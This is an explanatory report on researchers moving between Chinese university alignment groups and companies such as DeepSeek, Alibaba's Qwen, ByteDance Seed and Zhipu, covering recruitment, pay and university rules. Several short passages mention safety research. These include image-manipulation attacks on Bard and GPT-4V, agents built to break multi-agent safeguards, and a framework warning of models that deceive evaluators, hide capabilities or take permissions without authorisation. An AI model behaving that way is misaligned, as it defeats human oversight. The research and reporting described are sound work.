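# Movement of researchers between Chinese university alignment groups and AI companies

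## Which university groups and companies are involved, and what do they mean by alignment?

In artificial intelligence, alignment means making a model behave as intended. Several Chinese universities have research groups that publish regularly on alignment. These groups have close ties to the companies that build China's large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Professors start or advise companies, doctoral students intern at them, and many graduates take jobs at DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance Seed or Zhipu.

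Some of the researchers who move trained in safety work, whose stated aim is to find, measure or reduce harm from a model. Their new employers compete largely through capabilities work, whose stated aim is to make a model better at tasks. It is unclear whether these researchers still use their safety expertise after the move or end up making models more capable. Nobody seems to have published a count of the moves. The evidence comes from career pages, author lists, job postings and company reports, and it is most detailed for people who publicize their work. It contains almost nothing about someone who joined a company in 2024 and stopped publishing.

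### The university groups

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, collected papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, plus some specialised scientific ones) from April 2023 to May 2024. It found nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months of that period, up from about 6 a month in the seven months before.

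Concordia also named 11 key research groups, most of them in universities. To qualify, a group needed one researcher listed among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers usually appear, on at least three of the papers. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups under a looser rule. Concordia dropped five of those, merged two and added four, so the total depends a good deal on how strict the rule is.

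These counts are out of date. They predate the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, and Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. The largest contributors are not necessarily universities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory with roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database.

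Four university groups matter most for the traffic into companies.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *China-related AI safety and governance*, counts Yaodong Yang's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR) at Peking University among the major academic laboratories that publish safety research on frontier systems. Yang's faculty profile, *Yaodong Yang*, gives his fields as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, lists more than 70 papers at leading conferences and does not mention safety. The latest award on the profile dates from 2022, so it is a better guide to his earlier work than to what the laboratory does today. By 2024 Concordia was citing his papers on fitting models to social norms and on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one.

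At Tsinghua University, Minlie Huang leads the Conversational AI group (CoAI), whose main field is dialogue systems. Concordia's list combines CoAI and another Tsinghua centre into one entry because Huang led the relevant safety work at both. Jun Zhu leads the Statistical AI and Learning Group (TSAIL), also at Tsinghua, and its two safety papers in Concordia's survey are about attacks. In one, TSAIL and the company RealAI tested whether manipulated images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. In the other, TSAIL built a team of chat agents to break the safeguards of systems in which several AI agents work together.

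The natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai (Fudan NLP) covers the widest range of safety topics of the four groups in Concordia's account. Its researchers worked on unlearning (making a model forget particular material), watermarks for machine-written text, agents that follow social norms, and ToolSword, a framework for examining what goes wrong when a model uses external tools.

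None of the four groups works only on safety. Calculating safety's share of a group's output would require a count of all its papers, and Concordia counted only frontier safety papers. Its monthly averages add up to roughly 130 papers by Chinese authors over thirteen months, or about a dozen for each of the 11 key groups if they wrote all of them and none jointly. That would be a minority of the output of a large laboratory that publishes several dozen papers a year. The estimate is crude because Concordia left out safety papers on smaller models, joint papers count for more than one group, and a single group may be far above the average. It is reasonable to guess that safety papers were a minority of the output of the two Tsinghua groups and Fudan NLP in 2023 and 2024, but this guess is much less certain for PAIR.

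### The companies

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Qwen is both a family of models and the team that builds them at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Both publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and adapt them. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, citing a Stanford analysis, reports that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded language model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That month, 63 percent of newly adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. Training decisions made by a few dozen people in Hangzhou can therefore affect many models that others build.

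ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does its model research in a team called Seed. According to the Taiwanese news report *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* (UDN), Seed started in 2023, has laboratories in mainland China, Singapore and the United States, and works on generative media, AI for science, robotics, and language models that also handle images.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. According to Caixin Global, its three founders, Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, met there and started the company in June 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Knowledge Engineering Group is separate from Huang's and Zhu's groups, and its best-known earlier product was AMiner, a search engine for academic papers. Tsinghua researchers were thus moving into the model business before most of the alignment research discussed here, and safety played no special part in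 starting that movement.

80,000 Hours lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai among the Chinese employers that may have posts for safety researchers. It says most companies on its list have done at least some relevant work, but warns that a recruit might reduce risk or might just speed up the technology. The ChinaTalk essay, whose author lived in Beijing, describes few alternatives beyond an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of positions, with no established path after those. This is one observer's account, but it is consistent with how few institutions anyone names.

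### Post-training and RLHF

Much of what an alignment researcher can offer these companies falls under post-training, which is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Before post-training, the model can continue a document, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers usually start with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

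In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give each answer a numerical score that predicts people's preferences. Developers then train the main model to raise that score. They commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is imperfect and training hard against it tends to produce bad answers that score well.

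RLHF can make a model safer or more capable, depending on what the raters prefer. They might favour refusing a request for a nerve agent recipe, for example, or writing cleaner code. Where answers can be checked automatically, as in much of mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with that check, and human preferences then play no part in the scoring. Companies often call all of this "alignment", including the training that makes a model better at reasoning or using tools.

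### Content safety and frontier safety

"Safety" also has several meanings. Concordia points out that the usual Chinese term, 人工智能安全, covers both safety and security, so it can refer to protecting a company's systems from attackers. Even excluding security, the term covers two rather different kinds of work.

Content safety means preventing outputs that are illegal, harmful to users or barred by Chinese regulators. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs a platform that evaluates it. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of Western AI safety institutes, CAICT checks model outputs for issues including gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". Agreement with the Party's definitions of safety is also a substantial part of the tests that the Cyberspace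 Administration of China, the internet regulator, sets for models, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*. HRIC (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research from July 2026 which found that political requirements are increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

Frontier safety deals with severe risks from advanced models, such as weapons misuse, cyberattack, deception and loss of control. Two of the test sets in Concordia's survey are examples of this work. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has questions on biological and chemical harms, malware and the management of critical infrastructure. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, includes tests for "power-seeking", a tendency to acquire more influence or resources than a task needs.

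A researcher can be excellent at either content safety or frontier safety and have little experience of the other. Chinese law also treats them differently. The September 2026 version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide capabilities or acquire permissions without authorisation. But The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do, and that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A company therefore has to staff content safety in some form, but has more choice about whether to staff frontier safety.

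SemiAnalysis also reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, including all four employers, and found published safety results for 31, counting ordinary tests for toxic output. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model. Companies may well test in private, so the review is evidence of what they disclose, but only weak evidence of how many people do this work.

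### What an "alignment team" does

Yu Wu heads the LLM Alignment Team at DeepSeek. He says the team advances model capabilities in writing, question answering, AI search, general reasoning, general agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and safety. His recent research applies large-scale post-training and reinforcement learning to reasoning, planning, tool use and problem-solving. The team is best known for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on worked examples, and Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. By the definitions used here, this is capabilities work.

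Before joining DeepSeek, Wu helped build speech models at Microsoft Research Asia, and his doctorate is from Beihang University, outside the four groups, so he isn't an example of a safety researcher whom a company redirected. His self-description is still useful because it shows what a leading Chinese company includes under "alignment". Safety is sixth on the list. The list doesn't show how many people work on each item, but a graduate could join this team with the title "alignment researcher" and do no safety work.

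DeepSeek also uses "alignment" in its other sense. In its public document on how it trains models, the company says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, and uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The document, as reported, does not indicate which team does this work. One Alibaba report covers alignment measures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening together, according to *AI Safety in China #20*.

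ByteDance now uses "alignment" for frontier safety work. In October 2026 its Seed lab set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to an internal email cited in TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, explains alignment in this context as keeping a model's behaviour consistent with human intentions and safety constraints. The department's remit includes safety evaluation, protective systems, risk monitoring and the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It absorbs ByteDance's Responsible AI team, and a team of that name was one of the few company groups on Concordia's list in 2024.

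Even there, the distinction is not entirely clear. Lianhe Zaobao reports that people at Seed now think safety and alignment determine whether models can be used at large scale, which is as much a commercial reason for the work as a protective one. Some members of Seed's chat model team are also moving into the department. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) reports that ByteDance had already created a separate department for AI data and safety in August, at the same level as Seed, so a ByteDance job title that includes "safety" could refer to either department.

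The term is ambiguous in academic research too. Concordia defines alignment research as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society, and it found more papers in that category than in any other. But it also says the field has moved on from improving RLHF, which suggests that some earlier "alignment" papers were about a training method with uses well beyond safety. A recruiter may see a doctoral student with three such papers as a reinforcement learning engineer, even if the student's publication list looks like a safety specialist's.

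Lianhe Zaobao reports that until October 2026, Chinese model developers mostly handled safety and alignment within company-wide compliance systems. Seed was reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China to give them their own department. Finding safety specialists from earlier years therefore requires looking in compliance units as well as alignment teams, and checking what people in both worked on.

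## How do doctoral students get into AI companies?

Doctoral students usually first make contact with a company through a supervisor, a joint laboratory (run by a university and a company together) or a shared paper. They then do an internship and often publish a paper that lists both affiliations. Near graduation, the company may offer them a full-time job through campus recruitment. Students can skip steps, and no public source seems to follow a whole cohort from start to finish. ByteDance describes its terms for students in some detail, but most of the evidence for DeepSeek and Alibaba is indirect and comes from author lists, job postings and press reports.

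### First contact

At this stage the student is still working on a university project. The student and supervisor choose the topic and decide when to publish, and the university normally supplies the compute (the processors and running time needed to train a model).

Doctoral students can come into contact with a company by co-writing a paper with it. According to Mint's *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble*, scholars at Tsinghua, Peking and Nanjing universities co-wrote one of DeepSeek's main papers. A student on such a project has shown the company what they can do before they apply.

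ByteDance also gives money to students directly. Its 2026 scholarship is open to university students anywhere who graduate in June 2027 or later, and they can submit unfinished research. ByteDance asks for one or two recommendation letters that state the adviser's name, institution and main research areas. Each winner gets 200,000 yuan and the supervisor gets a research grant of 100,000 yuan, and there were 67 winners in the first five years, according to Machine Heart's *ByteDance Scholarship Goes Global*. Although very few students win, ByteDance learns from every application which laboratory a promising student works in and what the laboratory does.

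Doctoral students can also get into AI companies through conferences, a route that depends less on the supervisor. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba's advertising unit planned events around the December 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, as The Star's *China's ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent seek fresh talent at 'Olympics of AI'* (2024) reported.

### The internship

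ByteDance's best-known student programme was Top Seed, which the Seed team ran for doctoral students and new doctoral graduates. When ByteDance launched the internship, it promised that interns could form their own research groups, with mentors and ample compute and data. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program* also let interns choose their own topics, work remotely and collaborate with universities, gave them the same access and resources as full-time staff, and encouraged them to publish.

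Students had a lot of freedom on paper, but they had to apply within ByteDance's fields: language models, computing infrastructure, multimodal generation, multimodal understanding ("multimodal" models handle images or sound as well as text), speech, AI for science, and robotics. Safety was not on the list, and ByteDance sent applicants interested in "AI safety" to a separate programme called Soaring Star, together with those interested in search, advertising, privacy and security, and hardware. The Chinese term for "AI safety" is broad, so it is hard to know how many of the safety posts concerned the behaviour of models.

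Top Seed's topics included reward models for very long agent tasks and large-scale reinforcement learning for agents, so a student from an alignment group who had studied how reward models fail could have contributed. But its stated purpose was to push "the boundaries of AI", so the work would mostly have been on capabilities.

For the class of 2027, ByteDance merged Top Seed into a broader scheme that also takes undergraduates and master's students. ByteDance's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* again has no safety field. The topics nearest to safety are model personality, the use of feedback from users, and evaluation of image and video models. The list also includes multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is close to Yaodong Yang's specialism at Peking University.

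| ByteDance programme | Who could apply | Main fields | Is safety listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Seed | New PhDs graduating September 2025 to August 2026; interns graduating from September 2025 | Language models, infrastructure, multimodal models, speech, science, robotics | No |
| Soaring Star | Doctoral candidates | AI applications, search, advertising, security, hardware | Yes, as "AI safety" |
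| Seed campus recruitment | Graduates at all levels, September 2026 to August 2027; interns graduating later | Foundation models, vision, speech, machine learning systems, applications, robotics | No |
| Seed Responsible AI internship | Doctoral students, 2026 start | How AI systems work, and guidance on making them safe | Yes |

Seed did take doctoral interns for safety research, but outside Top Seed, as the last row shows. TikTok's listing *Research Scientist Intern (Seed Responsible AI)* invited students to join the team that ByteDance later moved into its new alignment department. A version on the job board Internexxus, *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026), lists pay of $60 an hour and possible locations in the United States, China and Singapore. The rate may well apply only to the American posts. ByteDance gave no figure for Top Seed interns but promised pay "far exceeding the industry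 average".

DeepSeek's fairly young team also included current students, alongside graduates of leading Chinese universities, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025). Yicai Global's *Alibaba, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Titans Vie for AI Talent* reports that Alibaba competes with ByteDance for the same recruits. There is too little evidence to compare DeepSeek's and Alibaba's eligibility rules, fields or pay with ByteDance's, or to assume that their interns have the same freedom to choose topics.

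### A paper with two affiliations

An internship can produce a paper that lists both the university and the company as affiliations. The student gets a publication, which may count towards the doctorate, and the company gets a result it can use.

ByteDance's examples of successful interns are nearly all of this kind. One led development of HybridFlow, an open-source system for running reinforcement learning, which ByteDance says processes training data 1.5 to 20 times faster than earlier systems. Another was joint first author of COMET, a technique for training models split into specialised parts, which ByteDance credits with saving millions of hours of processor time. A third spent three years at Seed and was first author of a computer vision paper at a leading conference. A university group could hardly have tested the first two at that scale without a company's cluster.

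It is less clear who decides whether a student's work can be published. ByteDance "encourages" publication, and a 2025 notice for student researchers at Seed, copied by the job board Huzzle, mentions the possibility of publishing papers and applying for patents. Neither statement gives students a right to publish. A company that supplies the code, data and computing cluster is in a strong position to object, and it has more reason to object to a paper on how to break its model than to one on faster training. There seems to be no public evidence on whether companies have objected to students' papers.

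A double affiliation shows that a student worked with a company at some point, but not who proposed the topic, who paid for the computing, or whether the student later took a job there.

### The campus offer

Students who are about to graduate can apply for campus posts. At ByteDance's Seed team, applicants usually have three to five technical interviews and one with human resources, and they can be in only one ByteDance application process at a time. New graduates and the best interns may also qualify for an extra incentive scheme. Once students become full-time employees, the company normally sets their priorities and controls what they publish.

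*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) gives the best available picture of how open these companies are to newcomers. The study, for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. On 23 June 2026, technical postings on the companies' careers sites asked for at least 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at leading American laboratories. Campus postings made up nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles.

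The 1.6 figure depends heavily on how postings that state no requirement are counted. Wu and colleagues write in one note that they counted these as zero years, but in a note to their chart they write that they did so only for campus postings and left out any others without a figure. Under the first rule, a senior job whose advertisement doesn't mention experience would lower the average.

Among postings that state a number, the average experience required is 3.4 years in China and 5.5 in the United States. If Wu and colleagues pooled the postings in the same way for both Chinese averages, slightly more than half of the postings behind the 1.6-year average must have stated no number and been counted as zero. The gap between the countries is real, but for ordinary jobs about two years is a safer estimate than four. The two-year estimate is also biased, because it leaves out campus postings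 that state no number, which matter most to students.

Job postings are also a poor guide to how many people get hired, because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. "Experience" is hard to measure for doctoral students, since someone who has interned at Seed for three years could reasonably claim three years or zero.

Wu and colleagues link the campus hiring partly to government policy. The education ministry runs campaigns that aim to give every graduate looking for work at least five job listings. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company hires for ability over experience. Geography probably helps too. Of the postings that give a location, 93 percent include Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63 percent include Beijing. The four main alignment groups are all in Beijing or Shanghai, so many of their students could take an internship without leaving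 their city.

### Who works at DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's author lists give some idea of who reaches AI companies by this route. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the publication records of 211 of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations could be traced, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, when there were seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

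In the first study, 53 authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. Peking University and Tsinghua, which both have major alignment groups, are therefore important sources of staff for DeepSeek. But both universities are large, and someone with a link to Peking University may not have worked with Yang or on alignment at all.

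Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people. The median author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. This is compatible with Times Higher Education's report of a young team, because a productive doctoral student in machine learning can graduate with a similar record and no previous job. A company that recruits on campus can therefore hire people who are both junior and well published.

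Much of the prestige reflected in the citation figures came after researchers joined DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston collected the figures in February 2025, so the counts presumably include citations of DeepSeek's own 2024 papers. The median had risen to 681 by the update, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 work.

Some of the author profiles may also be wrong. The data come from OpenAlex, a research catalogue that listed some of the supposed DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with a children's hospital in Boston or the drug company Otsuka. The average author had 61 publications, which is a lot for a young engineering team. Some profiles probably belong to namesakes or mix several people together. Including foreign namesakes would make the workforce look more international than it is, so the finding that over half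 never left China is probably safe, but the individual career histories are less reliable.

DeepSeek's contributor lists are of little use for finding safety staff. The paper on its V3 model lists contributors under research and engineering (148 people), data annotation (30), and business and compliance (17), and a safety specialist could be in any of these groups. The company's first paper named a separate compliance team of seven but did not credit them as authors, so a search of author lists alone would have missed them.

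### What the market pays for

AI companies now compete fiercely for people who have already made the move. The most famous case is Guo Daya, who joined DeepSeek after finishing a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in 2023 and became a core contributor to its R1 reasoning model. In April 2026 the business outlet LatePost, relying on unnamed sources, reported that he had moved to ByteDance. His pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to the summary in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). LatePost also reported that Alibaba had offered to put him in charge of its post-training work, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節*.

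ByteDance disputes the rumoured pay. Li Liang, a vice-president of its Douyin Group, said that all technical staff at Seed have the same pay structure of cash and two kinds of options, which Yicai Global (2026) reports vest over four years. Li said Seed had not recently hired anyone on close to 100 million yuan a year, but that some staff could end up with several hundred million yuan after four years if the business did very well, which would average out to roughly the rumoured sum. The dispute is therefore mainly over whether a possible gain on options counts as pay. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* still describes the move as "reported", so it is best to treat both the move and the amount as unconfirmed.

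*Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives a more conservative figure of 20 million yuan for the best annual packages. That is still about as much as ByteDance's scholarship would pay all 67 past winners and their supervisors combined at its 2026 rates. Citing other Chinese outlets, ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left leading internet companies in a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent.

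Companies are using higher pay and stock options to recruit or keep AI researchers. Yicai Global cites industry estimates that rivals offer DeepSeek's researchers at least double their pay, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms ByteDance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150 percent pay increases* reports similar offers from Tencent to senior staff at other companies. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance has responded with special stock options for its AI team, and that Beijing now restricts foreign travel for some AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

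These are senior people, and a new graduate's offer will be far smaller, but students can see which skills companies want. None of the following three sources lists safety among them. TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026) lists visual AI platforms, infrastructure, training infrastructure and reinforcement learning. A headhunter interviewed by Xu Xiaofei (徐晓飞, 2026), in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, said that companies had spent the previous two years competing for specialists in pre-training. Yicai Global reports that the recruitment firm Hudson RPO found one suitable candidate for every two AI jobs in China, with severe shortages in reinforcement learning, large-model algorithms and multimodal algorithms.

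Reinforcement learning is the obvious overlap with alignment. One doctoral student might use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, while another might use it to train a model to finish longer programming tasks. They learn much the same engineering, but the second student's thesis is much closer to the topics on Seed's recruitment page. If the job market influences students, it may affect which problems they work on more than which methods they learn.

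No published study appears to measure whether competition from AI companies changes doctoral students' thesis topics. Such a study would need to compare topics in the same groups before and after that competition increased sharply, ideally alongside those of students with similar training but weaker job prospects. The one relevant data series is Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers, which rose while companies were already hiring heavily for their language models. The job market therefore did not stop the field from growing during that period, although the field could have grown faster without the hiring. The count ends two years before the reported job offers of 2026.

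## What do professors do in the companies they found or advise?

Professors can found an AI company, advise one or run a joint laboratory with one without giving up their university jobs, and Chinese law and government policy encourage all three. Of the companies linked to Minlie Huang, Yaodong Yang and Jun Zhu, only RealAI is known for selling safety services. The others make emotional chatbots, robots and video models. It is fairly easy to find out what these companies sell, but much harder to find out how much time the professors spend on them, what the professors earn from them, or how involved their students are.

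### The rules on outside work

Chinese public universities own the results their researchers produce as part of their jobs or mainly with university resources. A professor who wants to build a company on such a result therefore needs the university's agreement. CSET's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Conversion* (2021), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the law as amended in 2015, contains the terms. The university can sell the result, license it or exchange it for shares in a company. The researchers can also develop it commercially themselves under an agreement with the university, which remains the owner. They can't take the technical materials or data for themselves. In an alignment group, these would presumably include a dataset of human preferences built with university money.

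The people who made important contributions to producing a result or bringing it to market must receive at least half of the net income from its sale or licence, or at least half of any shares issued in return for it. If a university received 10 percent of a start-up in return for software, for example, the main contributors would be entitled to at least 5 percent between them. The law doesn't specify how they divide the money or shares, or whether a doctoral student who wrote much of the code counts as a main contributor. The minimum doesn't cover any founder's shares a professor holds that the company didn't issue in return for university technology.

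Under guidance from the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (2019), researchers at public institutions can apply for up to three years' leave to found a company and, if it isn't yet profitable, can extend the leave once by up to three more. Total leave can't exceed six years at any one institution. Universities can't make rank, age or a patent a condition of leave. When the founders return, universities can exceed their normal staffing limits to give them posts of at least the same grade.

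Researchers who want to keep teaching can found a company or take a part-time company post alongside their university job. Universities should normally approve this as long as the university job doesn't suffer. Part-timers can receive pay, bonuses and shares on the same terms as the company's employees. Universities can also second researchers to a company under a three-way agreement that covers their duties, pay and the rights to any results.

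These national limits still appear to be in force. Nankai University's January 2025 rules cite the 2019 guidance as a basis, and Shanghai's 2025 rules on researchers who start companies keep the limit of three years' leave plus three more. Shanghai lets founders whose company is still unprofitable after the first leave return to their posts and continue with the company part-time, without using up the remaining leave. The national legislature's 2026 work plan lists a first reading of a revised Teachers Law but no amendment to the 2015 law. The revision may lead to changes in university rules, since Beijing Normal University's 2025 rules on outside posts cite the existing Teachers Law as a basis.

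Individual universities can be stricter about part-time work. Peking University's handbook for staff applying for outside posts limits this work to 60 days a year, including holidays. No more than 22 of those days, and no more than one a week, can come out of working time. A professor who kept to the limit could review research plans and attend meetings but could hardly run a company.

Peking University professors and their outside employers also can't use the university's students, staff, equipment, money or premises for this work unless both the department and the university approve. The university has separate rules for outside posts that arise from technology transfer or from its own strategic cooperation agreements. Those rules could well cover joint laboratories, so the 60-day limit and the bar on using students might not apply there. Doctoral students in joint laboratories are especially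 likely to work on a company's problems.

At Tsinghua, where Huang and Zhu work, applicants for outside posts must state the annual pay and how many days they will work per week and per year. The application form sets no limit on days. The company has to supply a letter covering the duties, workload, pay, ownership of intellectual property and liability. The professor's department has to explain why the post is necessary and how it relates to the university's work. Staff research results belong to Tsinghua, and individuals can't license them to the company. Anyone who takes leave to found a company also needs an approved plan for the results involved.

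Some universities restrict the type of outside post that staff can hold. Southwest University's 2021 rules bar staff from important company positions such as legal representative, chair, manager or head of finance. It is open to interpretation whether this includes chief scientist. Beijing Normal University prohibits outside posts that benefit neither the discipline nor the university's standing or influence. An AI researcher could probably meet that condition as easily at a chatbot company as at a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour. The national limits on leave are also the same for both kinds of company.

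### Minlie Huang and Lingxin

Huang studies dialogue systems, text generation and sentiment analysis. Tsinghua University's *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?* describes two of his group's chatbots. The Emotional Chatting Machine, which attracted international press coverage in 2017, learned from 23,000 sentences on the Chinese blogging service Weibo that people had labelled by emotion. The later Emohaa is for people with anxiety, depression or insomnia. It combines exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy with open-ended chat, in which isolated users can talk about their problems.

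The group tested Emohaa on 134 people over two weeks. Some used only the exercises, some also used the open-ended chat, and a control group used neither. Both groups of users reported fewer symptoms at the end. In a three-week follow-up, anxiety and insomnia were slower to return among those who had used the chat. The trial was small and short, and it had appeared only as a preprint when Tsinghua described it, so it is weak evidence of lasting benefit.

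Huang and another Tsinghua researcher founded Lingxin Intelligence to bring the group's chatbot models to market. TechNode dates the company to late 2021. In August 2023 Lingxin began invitation-only tests of Echo, a language model for empathy and companionship that it had developed with Huang's university group. Zhipu had invested in Lingxin in 2021 and 2023, and in September 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Zhipu had bought the whole company. An industry insider put Lingxin's value at hundreds of millions of yuan.

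The stated purpose of these products was to support users and keep them company, so safety was not their main focus, but they still needed safety work. Huang said that such chatbots should operate under human supervision for now, and stressed the importance of detecting early signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that misses those signs could do serious harm, so a researcher who works on detecting them is doing content safety, even if customers are paying for conversation.

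Huang also said the aim was to help people deal better with others in their lives, and that he did not want users to depend on the chatbots or treat them as best friends. That goal could conflict with selling a companion, particularly if revenue depends on how often people return. Neither Tsinghua nor TechNode says how Lingxin planned to charge for Echo or whether it measured users' dependence.

It is unclear what role, if any, Huang has had at Zhipu since the purchase. TechNode's report on the deal doesn't mention a post for him, and founders who sell a company may stay to run the product, become advisers or leave altogether. Huang already had an institutional connection to Zhipu, which came out of the Tsinghua computer science department where he works, according to TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025).

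Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, and not Huang, was the company's chief scientist when it went public in January 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026). Shortly after the listing, Tang wrote to staff that the GLM-5 model would launch soon and announced a new division, X-Lab, to explore new model architectures and incubate projects. A chief scientist can therefore be closely involved in a company's research plans, but an adviser with a similar-sounding title may have much less influence, so titles are a poor guide to what a professor does.

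Because the university group helped develop Echo, Tsinghua may have owned part of the technology, and under the university's rules Huang could not have licensed that part to Lingxin himself. The reports on the sale don't include the terms of any licence, which would show whether the university and the students who contributed gained from the technology that ended up at Zhipu.

### Yaodong Yang and PsiBot

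Yang works on both alignment and robotics. The Berggruen Institute's profile of Yang, a fellow there in 2024–2025, describes his focus as safe interaction between people and AI and aligning AI with human values. It also includes embodied AI, or AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. The profile credits him with a leading part in aligning several language models, including Baichuan 2, and lists him as chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute.

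PsiBot, also known as Lingchu Intelligence, is a robotics company that has a joint laboratory with Peking University for dexterous manipulation, the skilled handling of objects. *PsiBot makes robots*, an article by Hu for the business site Bamboo Works, names Wang Qibin as the founder. Wang previously led the robotics business of the online retailer JD.com.

Yang is reportedly chief scientist of the joint laboratory, but his connection with PsiBot is hard to confirm. Hu doesn't mention him, and Yang's Berggruen and Peking University profiles don't mention PsiBot, although the university page seems to predate the company. None of these sources supports calling him a co-founder.

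In March 2026 PsiBot, then about two years old, announced that it had raised 2 billion yuan ($280 million) in its first two funding rounds. Its robots scan barcodes and sort goods in places such as clothing warehouses. It designs key parts of the hardware but leaves most of the manufacturing to suppliers. It also offers other robot makers manipulation software and models that turn images and language into actions.

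PsiBot plans to spend the new money on larger logistics deployments and data collection. Language model developers can start with text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on physical tasks such as picking up a shirt. Robotics companies have to gather it from simulations, people operating robots remotely, and robots already at work. Hu thinks suppliers of this data and of the systems for training on it could become as important as robot makers, but notes that PsiBot still has to turn its early pilots into large deployments that bring in meaningful revenue.

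This is capabilities work. Hu doesn't describe a safety product or safety tests, though robots that work near people also need safety engineering. But PsiBot is a weak example of a company drawing a researcher away from safety. Yang's team won a dexterous manipulation contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, well before PsiBot existed, so a laboratory on that subject would continue research he was already doing.

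If Yang does hold both posts, his safety title is at a non-profit institute and his company role is in robotics. A count of his doctoral students working on safety and on robotics, before and after PsiBot began, would be more informative.

### Jun Zhu, RealAI and Shengshu

Zhu's group at Tsinghua has links to RealAI, which sells AI security, and Shengshu, which makes models that generate video. The group worked with RealAI on the tests of manipulated images against Google's and OpenAI's models. Their joint paper is good evidence of collaboration, but it doesn't establish that Zhu owns shares in RealAI or has a post there. Press coverage often associates Shengshu with Zhu's group, but this isn't enough to establish how he divides his time or who owns the technology.

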